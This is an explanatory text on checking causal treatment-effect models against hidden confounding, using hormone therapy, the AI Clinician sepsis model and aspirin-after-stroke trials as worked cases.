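One explanation, called the healthy-user effect, is that women who chose hormones were healthier, or took more care of their health, than women who did not. Toh and Manson (2012), in *An Analytic Framework for Aligning Observational and Randomized Trial Data*, list several others, including a difference in what the studies compared. The trial compared women assigned to start hormones with women assigned to a placebo, while most of the earlier studies compared current users with non-users. In those studies, a woman who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones and then stopped taking them might be missed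 or counted as a non-user. Since the risk was highest soon after starting, this could hide much of the harm.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, returned to the Nurses' Health Study and analysed it as a series of target trials. In each one they compared women who had just started oestrogen plus progestin with women who had not, and kept them in those groups even if they later changed their minds. Toh and Manson set the results beside those of the real trial:

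| Hazard ratio for coronary disease | Women's Health Initiative trial | Nurses' Health Study, reanalysed |
|---|---|---|
| All women, whole follow-up | 1.23 (0.99 to 1.52) | 0.99 (0.80 to 1.22) |
| All women, first two years | 1.55 (1.09 to 2.20) | 1.43 (0.92 to 2.23) |
| Less than 10 years since menopause | 0.89 (0.55 to 1.46) | 0.88 (0.63 to 1.21) |
| 10 years or more since menopause | 1.44 (1.10 to 1.87) | 1.13 (0.85 to 1.49) |

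(The abstract by Hernán and colleagues gives 0.96 and 1.42 for the nurses in the first two rows.)

The apparent protection of almost 40% disappeared, even though the data came from the same cohort. Hernán and colleagues conclude that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining difference from the trial. Women joined the trial at an average age of 63, whereas nearly 80% of the nurses who used hormones had started within two years of menopause (Bhupathiraju, Grodstein and colleagues, *Hormone Therapy Use and Risk of Chronic Disease*, 2017).

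The reanalysis doesn't rule out confounding. The overall ratios of 0.99 and 1.23 are statistically compatible, but the intervals are wide enough to allow for a moderate bias. Another group tried to remove the healthy-user effect by adjusting for signs of a healthy lifestyle, but this did not bring the observational results into line with the trial, as the title *Statistical adjustment for a measure of healthy lifestyle doesn't yield the truth* (2008) suggests. Lifestyle may not have been the main problem, or the recorded signs may have been poor measures of it.

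A validation team should check the study design before testing for hidden confounding. If the team compares the wrong groups or starts counting events too late, that test will not reveal the mistake.

### A harmful treatment that looks protective

Confounding alone can also reverse a result, as an invented example shows. Suppose 500 of 1,000 women are healthier than the rest. Their risk of a coronary event is 4% without treatment and 5% with it. The other 500 have risks of 12% and 15%. Doctors treat 80% of the healthier women and 20% of the others.

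| | Events among treated women | Events among untreated women |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier | 20 of 400 (5%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Less healthy | 15 of 100 (15%) | 48 of 400 (12%) |
| All | 35 of 500 (7%) | 52 of 500 (10.4%) |

The treatment raises the risk of an event by one percentage point in one group and three in the other, an average of two. Yet treated women as a whole have fewer events than untreated women, because most of the treated women were healthier to begin with.

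If the records include each woman's health, an analyst can compare women of similar health and find that the treatment is harmful. Without that information, a treatment-effect model will estimate τ = −0.034 for every woman and recommend the treatment to all of them.

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

An analyst who has only the bottom row of the table can still carry out a sensitivity analysis. One version is the E-value, which is the strength a hidden factor would need in order to produce the whole apparent effect. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

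E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Here the risk ratio is 7/10.4 = 0.67. Since it is below 1, the analyst inverts it to get 1.49, and the E-value is 1.49 + √(1.49 × 0.49), or about 2.3. A factor that is 2.3 times as common in untreated women as in treated women, and that multiplies the risk of an event by 2.3, could explain the entire benefit.

The formula comes from a limit on how much confounding can distort a risk ratio. If a factor is a times as common in one treatment group and multiplies risk by b, the distortion is at most

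a × b / (a + b − 1)

If a and b are equal, each must be 2.3 to produce a distortion of 1.49. A factor with a weaker link to treatment would need a stronger link to the outcome. In the example, poor health is four times as common among untreated women (80% compared with 20%) and triples the risk, so it could distort the ratio by up to 12/6 = 2, which is more than the 1.49 needed. The actual distortion is 1.86, enough to turn a true ratio of 1.25 into 0.67.

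The marginal sensitivity model instead limits how far a hidden factor U can shift the odds of treatment. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, use it in this form:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of treatment given X and U) / (odds of treatment given X alone) ≤ Γ

A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. In the example, half of all women receive treatment, so the overall odds of treatment are 1. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the healthier women and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for the others. Both differ from the overall odds by a factor of 4, so Γ is 4.

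An analyst doesn't know the real Γ, but can choose a value and calculate the range of treatment effects compatible with that value and the data. At Γ = 4, the effect could be anything from a benefit of 21.6 percentage points to a harm of 11.0 points. This range includes the true harm of two points, but is too wide to guide a doctor.

The analyst can also look for the critical value, the smallest Γ at which the range includes the possibility of no effect. Here it is 1.49. For example, a hidden trait could make an event certain and be present in 7% of treated women and 10.4% of untreated women. The trait would then account for every event and the treatment would do nothing, but the trait would shift the odds of treatment by a factor of only 10.4/7 = 1.49. This threshold is lower than the E-value because the marginal sensitivity model does not limit how strongly the hidden factor affects the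 outcome. The heart failure team's analysis used a Γ of only about 1.11, and many patients still lost their recommendation.

### Judging whether such a factor is plausible

Neither number is evidence that a factor of that strength exists. The best judges are clinicians who know what causes the disease and how doctors and patients chose the treatment. A statistician can help them by asking whether anything missing from the records raises the risk by a factor of 2.3 and, if so, whether it was also 2.3 times as common among untreated patients.

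Clinicians can judge whether a hidden factor is plausible by comparing its strength with that of a known cause, such as age. Among nurses who had never taken hormones, Grodstein and colleagues counted 114 major coronary events per 100,000 women a year under age 50 and 308 at ages 65 to 75, a ratio of 2.7. A hidden factor with a risk ratio of 2.3 would have to affect risk almost as much as that difference in age. Clinicians might believe this of severe frailty but not of regularly taking vitamins.

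In the real study of nurses, the adjusted ratio of 0.61 has an E-value of about 2.7. Adjusting for weight, smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and several other risk factors had only moved the ratio from 0.54 to 0.61. A careful team in 2000 could reasonably have doubted that an unrecorded factor would shift the ratio much more than all of these combined. Even if that doubt was correct, the team could still have been wrong about the treatment, because an E-value covers only confounding, not events that the study design missed.

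Comparing a hidden factor with recorded ones such as age or smoking helps clinicians think about its size, but it cannot set an upper limit. De Bartolomeis and colleagues point out that the true strength of confounding can differ by any amount from a strength calibrated on observational data alone.

Clinicians can often judge the direction of a bias better than its size. In *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026) give an example in which patients with head and neck cancer received proton therapy instead of conventional radiotherapy. In their synthetic data, 25% of the proton patients later had trouble swallowing, compared with 47% predicted under conventional treatment. The prediction model left out how far the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Patients with more spread may be more likely both to receive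 protons and to have trouble swallowing, so the omission would make protons look less useful than they are.

On the other hand, conventional radiotherapy may have improved since the model's training data were collected, which would make protons look better than they are. Meijerink and colleagues describe the conditions for their method as largely untestable and recommend going through each one with experts. An apparent benefit is more credible if every plausible bias works against the treatment, but here the biases point both ways, so the team needs a rough idea of how large they are.

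### Negative controls

In a falsification test, the team runs an analysis whose correct answer it already knows, so a wrong answer shows bias. One such test repeats the original analysis on a negative control outcome, which is an outcome the treatment cannot affect.

Suppose that 2% of the healthier women in the invented example and 6% of the others have accidental injuries, whether or not they take the treatment. The crude analysis gives injury rates of 2.8% among treated women and 5.2% among untreated women. Since a hormone tablet should not prevent accidents, the team has good reason to suspect that treated women were healthier from the start. The team can run the same check with coronary events before the first prescription, because the treatment cannot have affected them.

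The team can also replace the treatment rather than the outcome. Toh and Manson suggest comparing women who start hormones with women who start glaucoma drugs, which nobody expects to affect the heart. Both groups see doctors and fill prescriptions, so they should look after their health in more similar ways. If glaucoma drugs appeared to protect the heart compared with no treatment, the healthy-user effect would be the likely reason.

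These tests depend on a clinical judgement that the control shares the suspected confounder and is not itself causally linked to the treatment. Accidents may reflect general frailty but probably not cholesterol, so finding no association between hormone therapy and accidents would not rule out confounding by cholesterol. If the hormones caused dizziness, accidents would be a poor control. The tests also provide little information about the size of the bias for the outcome of interest.

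### Comparing observational estimates with a trial

When a trial exists, a team can check the observational estimate against it for the kinds of patients both include. Teams usually do this to decide whether to trust the observational data for patients the trial left out. Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation*, give the example of carfilzomib, a drug for multiple myeloma. A 2015 trial tested it in patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment. Different analyses of one observational dataset then reached conflicting conclusions about newly diagnosed patients.

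Their method starts with several observational estimates and compares each with the trial in the groups that both cover:

z = (observational estimate − trial estimate) / √(sum of their squared standard errors)

If z is too far from zero in any group, the team rejects that observational estimate. For patients outside the trial, it then reports an interval that covers the confidence intervals of all the remaining estimates. The team chose this cautious approach because some of those estimates may still be biased.

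Hussain and colleagues tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, which had followed an observational group alongside its trials. That group comprised 93,676 women, according to *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies* (2023), a later paper that used much the same data. The original observational data reproduced the trial fairly well, so the researchers created biased versions by leaving out selected women. They then divided the women into four subgroups using a pair of yes-or-no characteristics, such as smoking and drinking alcohol, hid the trial's results for two of the subgroups, and tried to recover them. Repeating this for 592 pairs gave 1,184 hidden results.

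| Method | Intervals that contained the hidden trial estimate | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all datasets in a standard meta-analysis | 3% | 0.260 |
| Keep all datasets and combine their intervals | 39% | 0.416 |
| Reject, then combine intervals | 45% | 0.081 |
| Use only the dataset known to be unbiased | 44% | 0.068 |

The method did about as well as if the team had known which dataset was sound, and it kept that dataset 99% of the time. The 45% looks low partly because the target was the trial's noisy estimate for a subgroup rather than the true effect. The result is encouraging, but the researchers built the biases themselves and made sure that one sound dataset was always present. A hospital with a single set of records can't be sure that those records are sound. An interval eight percentage points wide would also often be too wide to settle a decision about one patient.

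With enough data, a simple test for disagreement will reject an observational study for a bias too small to matter. De Bartolomeis and colleagues therefore use the trial to estimate the minimum strength of the hidden confounding. In the invented example, a large trial would find a harm of two percentage points. The marginal sensitivity model's range does not reach two points until Γ is 1.86, so the confounding must be at least that strong. This minimum is above the critical value of 1.49, so the team should not believe the apparent benefit. But it is also well below the true Γ of 4, so a team should not mistake it for the actual strength.

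The method assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics would respond the same way in the trial and in routine care. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also applied it to the Women's Health Initiative and report conclusions that agree with established epidemiological knowledge. This is a useful check, but an easier one than a case where the answer is unknown.

If the same assumption does not hold, a sound observational study can fail the test. In the hormone data, comparing the nurses' 0.61 directly with the trial's 1.24 would suggest severe hidden confounding, even though much of the gap came from comparing current users with new ones and younger women with older ones. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) examines what produced a bias once it has been found.

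### What a passed test leaves unproved

A biased observational estimate can pass the test because the trial is too small to reveal the bias. Suppose the trial in the invented example had 200 women in each arm, and the observational data were extensive enough to make their sampling error negligible. The gap between the two estimates would be 5.4 percentage points, enough to make a harmful treatment look beneficial, yet the test would detect it slightly less than half the time. With 1,000 women in each arm, the test would detect the gap about 99% of the time.

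Hidden confounding is harder to test for in subgroups. An observational study may match a trial on average but be badly wrong for some patients, because errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose a treatment raises every woman's risk by two percentage points, and an observational study overstates this harm by 0.5 points in 90% of women and understates it by 4.5 points in the other 10%. The study's average estimate is exactly right, but a treatment-effect model trained on it would estimate a 2.5-point benefit for that 10% and recommend a drug that harms them.

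*Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for this problem. The team chooses the characteristics that define the subgroups and how much bias it will tolerate. The test then checks whether the two studies differ by more than that in any subgroup, and gives a lower bound on the largest bias. If the bound exceeds the bias needed to explain away the effect in a subgroup of interest, the team discards the conclusion.

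This is much closer to what a treatment-effect model needs than a comparison of averages, but it is still limited by the trial's data. In a trial with 1,000 women per arm, a subgroup of one in ten has about 100 per arm. At the risks in the invented example, a simple comparison within that subgroup would detect the 4.5-point error only about one time in five. The team also cannot separate the affected women from the others if nobody recorded what distinguishes them.

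The test also provides no information about patients unlike those in the trial, as De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors often want advice most for these patients. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that the hormone trial included few of the younger women who might benefit. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease by age* combined the Women's Health Initiative's two hormone trials and reported a hazard ratio for coronary disease of 0.76 (0.50 to 1.16) in women less than 10 years past menopause and 1.28 (1.03 to 1.58) in those 20 or more years past it. The interval for the first group includes both a substantial benefit and some harm, so agreement with it is a weak test of an observational estimate.

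Agreement on one outcome also does not guarantee agreement on another. For stroke, the nurses taking oestrogen plus progestin had a relative risk of 1.45, very close to the trial's 1.41. A team that had used stroke to validate the nurses' data would then have accepted a coronary estimate of 0.64, although the trial first reported 1.29.

The same caution applies to other products. In the Swedish register study *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, hazard ratios for oral oestrogen, alone or with a progestin, ranged from 0.93 to 1.13, while tibolone, a synthetic hormone, had a ratio of 1.52. Before a hospital relies on a passing result, its clinicians need to consider whether the model's patients, outcome and drug match those in the trial, and whether doctors chose the treatment for different reasons for patients the trial left out.

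## The AI Clinician for sepsis: how a model can learn biased recommendations

Treating sepsis involves a sequence of decisions, whereas starting hormone therapy is a single one. Doctors adjust drugs every few hours, and each dose affects the patient's condition at the next decision. The AI Clinician is a model that learned a treatment rule for this sequence from past hospital records. Its developers published it in 2018, and other researchers have since examined the rule and the evidence for it.

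### Fluids or vasopressors

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection widens the blood vessels, so blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little blood. Doctors can raise the pressure with fluids through a vein or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally give fluids first, usually at least 30 ml per kilogram of body weight, then vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. The traditional target is a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg.

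Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs, while too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke. Trials have not settled how to balance the two. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent trials, one in intensive care and one in emergency departments, in which patients who received less fluid died about as often as those who received more. Doctors therefore dose similar patients differently, as they did in heart failure.

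### How the AI Clinician learned its rule

Reinforcement learning is a way of learning a sequence of decisions from their eventual results. A chess program can do this by playing millions of games and keeping the moves that tend to win. Nobody can experiment on patients like that, so Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one Boston hospital. They built the model in five steps:

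1. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. An algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar values, called states.
2. They divided the doses of each drug into five levels, including zero, which gave 25 possible combinations.
3. For each state and combination of doses, they counted how often patients moved to each other state in the next block. They left out moves that occurred fewer than five times.
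4. They gave a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.
5. An algorithm searched for the doses in each state that led to the highest expected reward.

The last step relies on a formula for the value of giving dose a in state s:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × V(s′)]

T is the probability of moving to the next state s′, R is any reward received on arrival, and V is the value of that state. The sum runs over all possible next states. The factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

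Suppose 60% of patients with low blood pressure move to a stable state after extra fluid, and 40% get worse. The stable state has a value of 80, because 90% of patients who reach it survive, and the worse state has a value of 20. Ignoring γ, the value of fluid is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56. If 70% become stable after a vasopressor, its value is 62, so the rule recommends the vasopressor.

The value of the stable state depends in turn on the doses that patients receive there. The algorithm therefore starts with an arbitrary dosing rule, calculates the value of every state, switches each state to its best dose and repeats until the doses stop changing. This lets it choose a dose that does little for blood pressure now but improves survival later.

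The calculation treats each move between states as an effect of the dose, so the assumption of no hidden confounding must now hold in every block. The data are also sparse, because the 13,666 patients in the training set could supply an average of at most about 13 blocks for each of the 750 × 25 = 18,750 pairs of state and dose.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the rule on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units in the United States. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. The rule recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while patients had received them 17% of the time. The rule's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions.

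### Scoring a rule that nobody followed

Those values came from off-policy evaluation. The heart failure team gave patients more weight if they had received a recommended dose that doctors seldom chose. When treatment involves several decisions, analysts multiply the weights from all the blocks:

weight = product over all blocks of (probability of the dose under the new rule / probability of the dose under the doctors' choices)

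If the new rule always recommends one dose, the top of the fraction is 1 when the patient received that dose and 0 otherwise. A single mismatch makes the whole product zero. Here is an invented example with two blocks:

| Patient | Doctors' chance of choosing the recommended dose | Received it both times? | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, then 50% | Yes | 4 | Died |
| B | 50%, then 20% | Yes | 10 | Survived |
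| C | 20%, then 10% | Yes | 50 | Survived |
| D | 50%, then 50% | No | 0 | Died |

The estimated survival under the new rule is (10 + 50)/(4 + 10 + 50), or 94%. This estimate depends almost entirely on patient C. If that patient had died, the estimate would have been 10/64, or 16%.

The longer the stay, the fewer patients match the rule throughout. If doctors choose the recommended dose half the time, only about one patient in 8,000 will match it for 13 blocks in a row. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the problem in a similar model with 750 states, built from the same Boston database. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had any weight in the estimate. Those patients had stayed for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with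 13 for all patients, so the estimate provided little information about long and complicated illnesses. Even a rule that copied the doctors' most common choice in each state matched only 167 patients.

In their own evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the recommended dose would be given 99% of the time and one of the other 24 combinations the rest of the time. This gives every patient some weight, but usually very little. Each of the other combinations has a probability of only about 0.04%, so one departure from the advice cuts a patient's weight by a factor of roughly 2,400, other things being equal.

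The score of 84.5 is also hard to believe. Survival is worth 100 and death −100, so the score implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% of the patients in that database died in hospital. Komorowski and colleagues write that attempts to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had failed for 10 to 15 years.

A rule of never giving either drug is a useful check, because doctors know it would be dangerous for patients in septic shock. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that this rule scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model the developers built. Gottesman and colleagues found that the same rule appeared to beat every other rule under one common scoring method. The only patients whose treatment matched the rule were those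 who received neither drug, and they were generally less sick.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agree that the score for never treating reflects only the healthiest patients, but argue that the AI Clinician does not have the same bias. If it did, they write, it would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is good evidence that the algorithm did not simply learn to withhold drugs, but not that the AI Clinician's score is accurate, because the same method had also rated a dangerous rule above the doctors.

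A later reconstruction strengthens that doubt. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, rebuilt the model with 20,496 intensive care stays and scored each treatment rule 250 times. The best scores were 92.9 for never treating, 90.4 for the full model, 82.6 for random doses and 53.3 for the doctors. Comparing best scores puts the doctors at a disadvantage, because it favours rules whose scores vary widely and theirs varied little. Still, random dosing also beat the doctors on this measure, so the model's higher score is very little evidence that it recommends better treatment.

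### Why patients whose doses matched lived longer

The second kind of evidence in the 2018 paper was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI Clinician's advice and rose as the difference grew. Confounding by severity can produce this pattern even if the advice is worthless.

Suppose a rule recommends no vasopressor for anyone. Doctors give none to the least sick patients, of whom 10% die. They give a low dose to sicker patients, of whom 25% die, and a high dose to the sickest, of whom 50% die. Mortality is lowest where the dose matches the rule's advice and rises with the gap between them, because the gap reflects only how sick the patient was.

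Gottesman and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose patients received and the dose recommended by their learned rule, by random dosing and by a rule of never treating. All three plots had the same U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Most dose levels were tiny compared with the largest doses patients received, so subtracting the recommended dose usually made little difference to the gap.

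The developers acknowledge another weakness in their plot. It averages the gap over a patient's stay, so a patient who receives a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

Testing the rule at other hospitals does not solve the problem, because doctors there also give more drugs to sicker patients and the same bias can appear in every database. Jeter and colleagues noted that the results were also inconsistent. Receiving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality in the Boston data but with no increase in the second database. The developers attribute the difference partly to the small Boston test set, and say it also reflects real uncertainty about whether restricting fluid is harmful.

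### Coarse states, long blocks and rare doses

The model assumes that a patient's current state contains everything relevant to the next dose. But two patients in the same state can differ in ways that are visible to the doctor and missing from the records. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through routes that nobody can measure electronically. Software may recommend more fluid to replace it even though the doctor can see that the patient is already overloaded with fluid.

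Confounding can produce bad recommendations for patients with severe organ failure. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned rules tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients. Nearly all of them had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With almost no untreated patients for comparison, the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment, which doctors rarely tried, might work better. Clinicians who looked at the recommendations could see that they made little sense.

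The boundaries between states are also somewhat arbitrary. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same data into 100 states several times, changing only the algorithm's random starting point. The resulting rules agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. A doctor could therefore receive different advice about the same patient because of a technical choice with no medical meaning.

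Four-hour blocks are also a problem because vasopressors act almost immediately. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a vasopressor, all within one block. The average pressure for the block may look normal, so the model could learn that vasopressors help patients with normal pressure. The developers concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and explain it as a compromise with the available data.

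Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, with one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. The AI Clinician's developers reply that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one unusual case proves little. They are right that the example cannot show what the published AI Clinician would do, but it does show how a rule can score well on average and still give alarming advice. This is a reason for clinicians to look at individual recommendations.

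The developers report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended combination of doses more than 5% of the time. They present this as a safeguard against recommending rare doses, but in the other 237 states doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less. Even 5% is low for a sequence of decisions, because at that rate only one patient in 8,000 will receive the recommended combination three times in a row.

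The developers also simulated 2.5 million patient stays under the doctors' usual doses. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%, but the simulation did not test what would happen under different doses.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend keeping new rules close to what doctors already do, reporting how many patients meaningfully affect the evaluation, and having clinicians review every stage, from the states to the final advice. They also suggest showing doctors several reasonable options instead of one. The advice would then match the treatment of more past patients, and the doctor would have to choose among the options. The developers accept that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, and their reply describes the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

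### Letting clinicians define unsafe doses

Clinicians can often recognize a dangerous dose even when they disagree about the best one. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four unsafe decisions. The group included several of the AI Clinician's developers. They first counted how often doctors had made these decisions in the Boston data:

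| Unsafe decision | Patient's condition | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Low arterial pressure and low central venous pressure | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid | Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 37.4% |

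(Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.)

The original AI Clinician made three of the four kinds of unsafe decision significantly less often than doctors, but the difference for withholding fluid was not significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe choices, the original model made 20,079, and the retrained model made 18,929, which was 12% fewer than the doctors.

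The comparison may be unfair to the doctors. They tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less sick in other respects, and may have had good reasons. Festor and colleagues note that there is no agreed threshold for low pressure and that a patient with a brain injury may need high pressure.

The retrained model still recommended thousands of doses that its developers had defined as unsafe, because a penalty discourages a choice without forbidding it. A hospital could have the software block such doses. But penalties and blocks catch only the errors that clinicians thought to define. They do not show whether the model's other recommendations, about 98% of the total, are any better than the doctors' choices.

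### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may later add a second, vasopressin. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a more recent study with a narrower question, guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but the best time remains uncertain.

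Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule for when to start vasopressin. Their study, OVISS, covered 14,453 patients at 232 hospitals. According to a summary by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), they trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere. Deciding when to start one drug is much simpler than choosing among 25 combinations in every block, and the test on patients from other hospitals was large.

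The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It recommended starting vasopressin about an hour earlier than doctors did, and at a lower norepinephrine dose (median 0.20, compared with 0.37). Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendations had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Lesnick, who summarized these results for the website JournalFeed, called the study interesting but not a reason to change his practice yet.

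This comparison has the same basic weakness as the AI Clinician's dose gap, although OVISS adjusted for recorded differences between patients. People who start vasopressin at a low norepinephrine dose may survive more often because they are less sick. In *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, Rimawi (2025) describes findings consistent with this explanation, in which survival depended more on how severe the sepsis was when vasopressin was started than on the exact timing.

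*Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that two large trials of vasopressin, VASST and VANISH, found no overall reduction in deaths. Among the less severely ill patients in VASST, however, 35.8% of those who received vasopressin died within 90 days, compared with 46.1% of those who received norepinephrine alone. This supports earlier use only tentatively because it is a subgroup result.

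*ABC'S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians appraise such studies, calls the benefit in OVISS larger than expected and advises caution. It cites a pooled risk ratio of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. The two results are closer than they look, because odds ratios make an effect seem larger than risk ratios do when deaths are common. If 40% of patients die under usual care, the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.88, just inside the trials' interval. OVISS could be right about timing, but past records cannot show whether it is.

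A randomized trial called VASSPR tests the timing of vasopressin more directly. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, it assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4, though doctors may depart from this for individual patients. The trial can show whether starting earlier helps on average, but it does not test whether a model can choose the right moment for each patient.

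Neither the AI Clinician study nor OVISS was a trial, so they don't show that giving doctors the model's advice improves survival. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) mentions an ongoing prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician, but the experiment it reports tested how doctors respond to the model's advice on written cases. In May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still described most of the evidence on such tools for fluid treatment as retrospective and suitable only for generating hypotheses.

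### Bias between patient groups

A model can also learn from unequal access to treatment. An invented example has two groups of 200 patients, and in each group half the patients have mild illness and half have severe illness. Treatment lowers everyone's risk of death by ten percentage points, from 20% to 10% in mild illness and from 60% to 50% in severe illness.

In group A, doctors treat half the patients at each level of severity. Group B has poorer access to intensive care, so doctors prioritize the sickest, treating 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The records do not include severity.

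| | Deaths among treated patients | Deaths among untreated patients | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | Benefit of 10 points |
| Group B | 42 of 100 | 28 of 100 | Harm of 14 points |
| Both groups | 72 of 200 | 68 of 200 | Harm of 2 points |

A model that can tell the groups apart will recommend treatment for group A and advise against it for group B, although both would benefit equally. If doctors follow the advice, group B will receive even less treatment. Removing the group label does not fix this, because the treatment looks slightly harmful in the combined data, so the model would recommend it to nobody. Other variables, such as hospital or insurance type, can also reveal a patient's group.

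Unequal testing can cause a similar problem. When a reading was missing, Komorowski and colleagues carried the previous one forward for a limited time. This common method may make a patient whom staff test less often appear as healthy as they were several hours earlier. If one group receives fewer tests, the model will more often assign that group's patients to the wrong state and give advice meant for someone healthier.

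Nguyen and colleagues warn that sepsis models can perform worse in groups that differ from the training patients, missing cases in some groups and raising false alarms in others. They discuss sepsis models in general and do not document biased dosing advice. The closest documented example here is the minimal treatment that Gottesman and colleagues' rules recommended for the sickest patients. Those patients were grouped by illness rather than by race or income, but the recommendation also resulted from a gap in which patients had received which treatments.

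A validation team should check overlap, recommendations and estimated outcomes separately for each group, and ask clinicians whether some patients reached intensive care later or received fewer tests in the past. Small patient numbers may limit what these checks can find. If an evaluation gives weight to only 25 patients, a group that makes up 5% of the hospital's patients will contribute one or two of them.

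## Aspirin after stroke: seventeen methods that failed validation

Randomization removes hidden confounding, a central problem with the sepsis models, but a model trained on a randomized trial can still mistake chance differences between patients for differences in how they respond to treatment. In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on two large trials of aspirin after a stroke. None gave consistently reliable estimates for patients outside the training data.

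### Two trials of the same drug

In an ischaemic stroke, a clot cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain. Aspirin makes further clots less likely but can cause bleeding, so it could help some patients and harm others.

| | International Stroke Trial | Chinese Acute Stroke Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 19,435 | 21,106 |
| Hospitals | 467 in 36 countries | 413 in China |
| Treatment | 300 mg of aspirin a day for 14 days | 160 mg of aspirin a day for four weeks |
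| Comparison | No aspirin | Placebo |
| Main outcome in the validation study | Death or dependency at six months | Death or dependency at four weeks |

Both trials found a small average benefit when patients started aspirin within 48 hours of their first symptoms. For every 1,000 patients treated, about 10 fewer died or had another stroke in the first few weeks. After several weeks or months, about 13 fewer were dead or dependent on others.

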